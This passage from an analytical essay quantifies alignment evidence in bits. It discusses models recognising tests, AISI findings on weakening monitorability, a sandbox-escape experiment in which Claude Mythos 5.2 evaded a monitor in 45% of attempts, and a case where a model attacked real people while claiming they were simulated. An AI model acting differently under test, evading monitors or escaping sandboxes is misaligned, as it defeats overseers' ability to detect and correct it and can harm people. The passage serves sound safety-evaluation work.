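| 10% | 2.24 | 34% |
| 25% | 1.47 | 24% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 15% |
| 75% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 100% | −0.15 | 9% |

This can happen even if the model has no plan or intention. The clinics' photographs amount to a test with r = 1, because every bad candidate in the ten-feature pool classifies them perfectly.

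More tests help only if different models recognize different tests. If the same quarter of misaligned models recognizes every test, the total weight can't exceed 2 bits, and the share of aligned models among those that pass every test can't exceed 31%.

Recognizing a test matters less if it doesn't affect behavior. An aligned model's output may mention that a scenario looks artificial even though the model acts as it would anywhere else. We therefore need to know how often recognizing a test changes what misaligned models do, which is much harder to measure than how often a model's output mentions a test.

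cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026. An automated judge with access to readings of the model's internal states scored the transcripts of its behavioral tests. In 43% of them, the judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three other Claude models were 32% to 36%. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed or by how much, as cheema points out. The 43% can't replace r in the formula, because it describes one model, whose alignment is the unknown, and includes changes in any direction.

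Discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test does not solve the problem. Anthropic chose its main case studies in one set of audits from transcripts without such remarks, but acknowledged that this was "far from enough" to rule out subtler recognition of a test. Ivanov quotes the published safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, in which the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not treat the result as much evidence.

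Another approach is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. If test and real sessions are mixed in equal numbers and the best possible guesser correctly identifies a fraction a of them, the frequency of any behavior can differ between tests and real use by at most 2a − 1. At 50% accuracy, the difference must be zero. At 60%, it can be up to 20 percentage points, which is still enough to hide a rare but serious behavior.

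The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, made this kind of comparison by checking whether models could tell its simulated coding sessions from its own staff's real use of a coding agent. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in these simulated sessions than in the standard tool AISI started from. A model's success gives only a lower limit on a, because a better guesser might notice cues that the model missed or did not report.

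A failed test can still be substantial evidence of misalignment even if the model thought the situation was artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in which the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In simulated repetitions, the model frequently gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model says about simulations.

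Suppose aligned models fail a test 1% of the time, and misaligned models that don't recognize the test fail it 90% of the time. If half of the misaligned models recognize the test and pass, a pass adds 0.8 bits of evidence for alignment, while a failure adds 5.5 bits against it.

### What AISI and METR found

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitors review an AI agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, so they can stop it before it does harm. The technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

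*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test. It also describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of episodes, and 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards turned off.

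If at least 45% of attempts produce no alert, as in the second experiment, then a monitor's silence provides at most log2(1/0.45), or 1.15, bits of evidence that no attempt took place. For the earlier models, the corresponding limit was above 2.7 bits. Both numbers apply only to that sandbox and to a monitor that could not read the model's reasoning. The monitor caught almost every case that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

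The experiment measured what models can do when researchers ask them to try, so it doesn't estimate how often they would try on their own. The 96% figure doesn't measure how often recognition changed the model's behavior. It is a reason to count fewer bits for a clean result, but evaluators can't use it to calculate how many. AISI similarly cautions that recognition could affect its sabotage tests and that they cover a limited number of scenarios.

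Anthropic's August report adds up its evidence in the way this section describes, but in words rather than numbers. It concludes that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior generally is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Of the four supporting arguments, two each make such misalignment "unlikely" (experience with earlier models and the results of Anthropic's alignment tests), and two each make it "somewhat unlikely" (the deliberately misaligned models and the details of the training process).

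The four arguments are not independent, because several of them assume that Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment. Suppose the odds of misalignment start out even and each argument adds two bits of evidence against it. If the arguments were independent, the chance of misalignment would fall to 0.4%. If there is also a 5% chance that a misaligned model would get past all four by hiding its behavior, the total drops from 8 bits to 4.2 and the chance of misalignment is 5%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic lists as limitations that models might be better at covert action than it believes and may recognize tests more often.

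METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published an outside review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

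This agreement adds few bits to the claim that the models are aligned. Risk depends on both the chance that a model is misaligned and the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. If both are small, the risk is tiny, but a model with an even chance of being misaligned can also pose a low risk if it is too weak to do much damage. In that case, the risk would rise as models became more capable, even if every test result stayed the same.

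Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Because the reviewers relied on Anthropic's report, their judgment is partly redundant with Anthropic's, and adding the two as though they were separate tests would count some of the same evidence twice.

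### A template for a full count

A reader can check a count of bits only if each entry is listed separately with the data behind it. The example in the last column combines the dermatologist's prior with the two overlapping checks from earlier in this section.

| Entry | What to report | Ten-feature pool |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | What counts as a good candidate, and on which inputs | 92% accuracy on phone pictures |
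| Pool | How the candidates were made, and the share of good ones with its uncertainty | 16 of 1,024, so −5.98 bits |
| Prior | Who wrote it, and what they had already seen | Dermatologist, before seeing any scores: +3.17 |
| First check | Pass rates among known good and known bad candidates, with sample sizes | 90% and 10%, from 1,000 of each: +3.17 |
| Each later check | The same rates among candidates that passed the earlier checks | 94% and 50%: +0.92 |
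| Exposure | Any training or repeated selection on a check, the number of earlier failures, and signs of test recognition | None |
| Total | Final log-odds and probability, with a range | 1.28 bits, or 71% (56% to 92%) |
| Confirmation | Score on labels that played no part in the choice | To be added after the choice |

The low end of the range applies if the second check repeats the first, and the high end applies if the two are independent. All of these totals hold only if the dermatologist's suspicions don't overlap with the checks. If the first check tests for the same features the dermatologist already distrusted, its pass rates need to be measured again among the candidates the prior favors.

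The pass rate among bad models on a misalignment test will usually be measured on models that somebody misaligned on purpose, and the entry should say so. Nobody knows the recognition rate, r, so the total should appear for several values of r. With the test described above and a 10% share of aligned models, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned if no misaligned model recognizes the test, and a 15% chance if half of them do.
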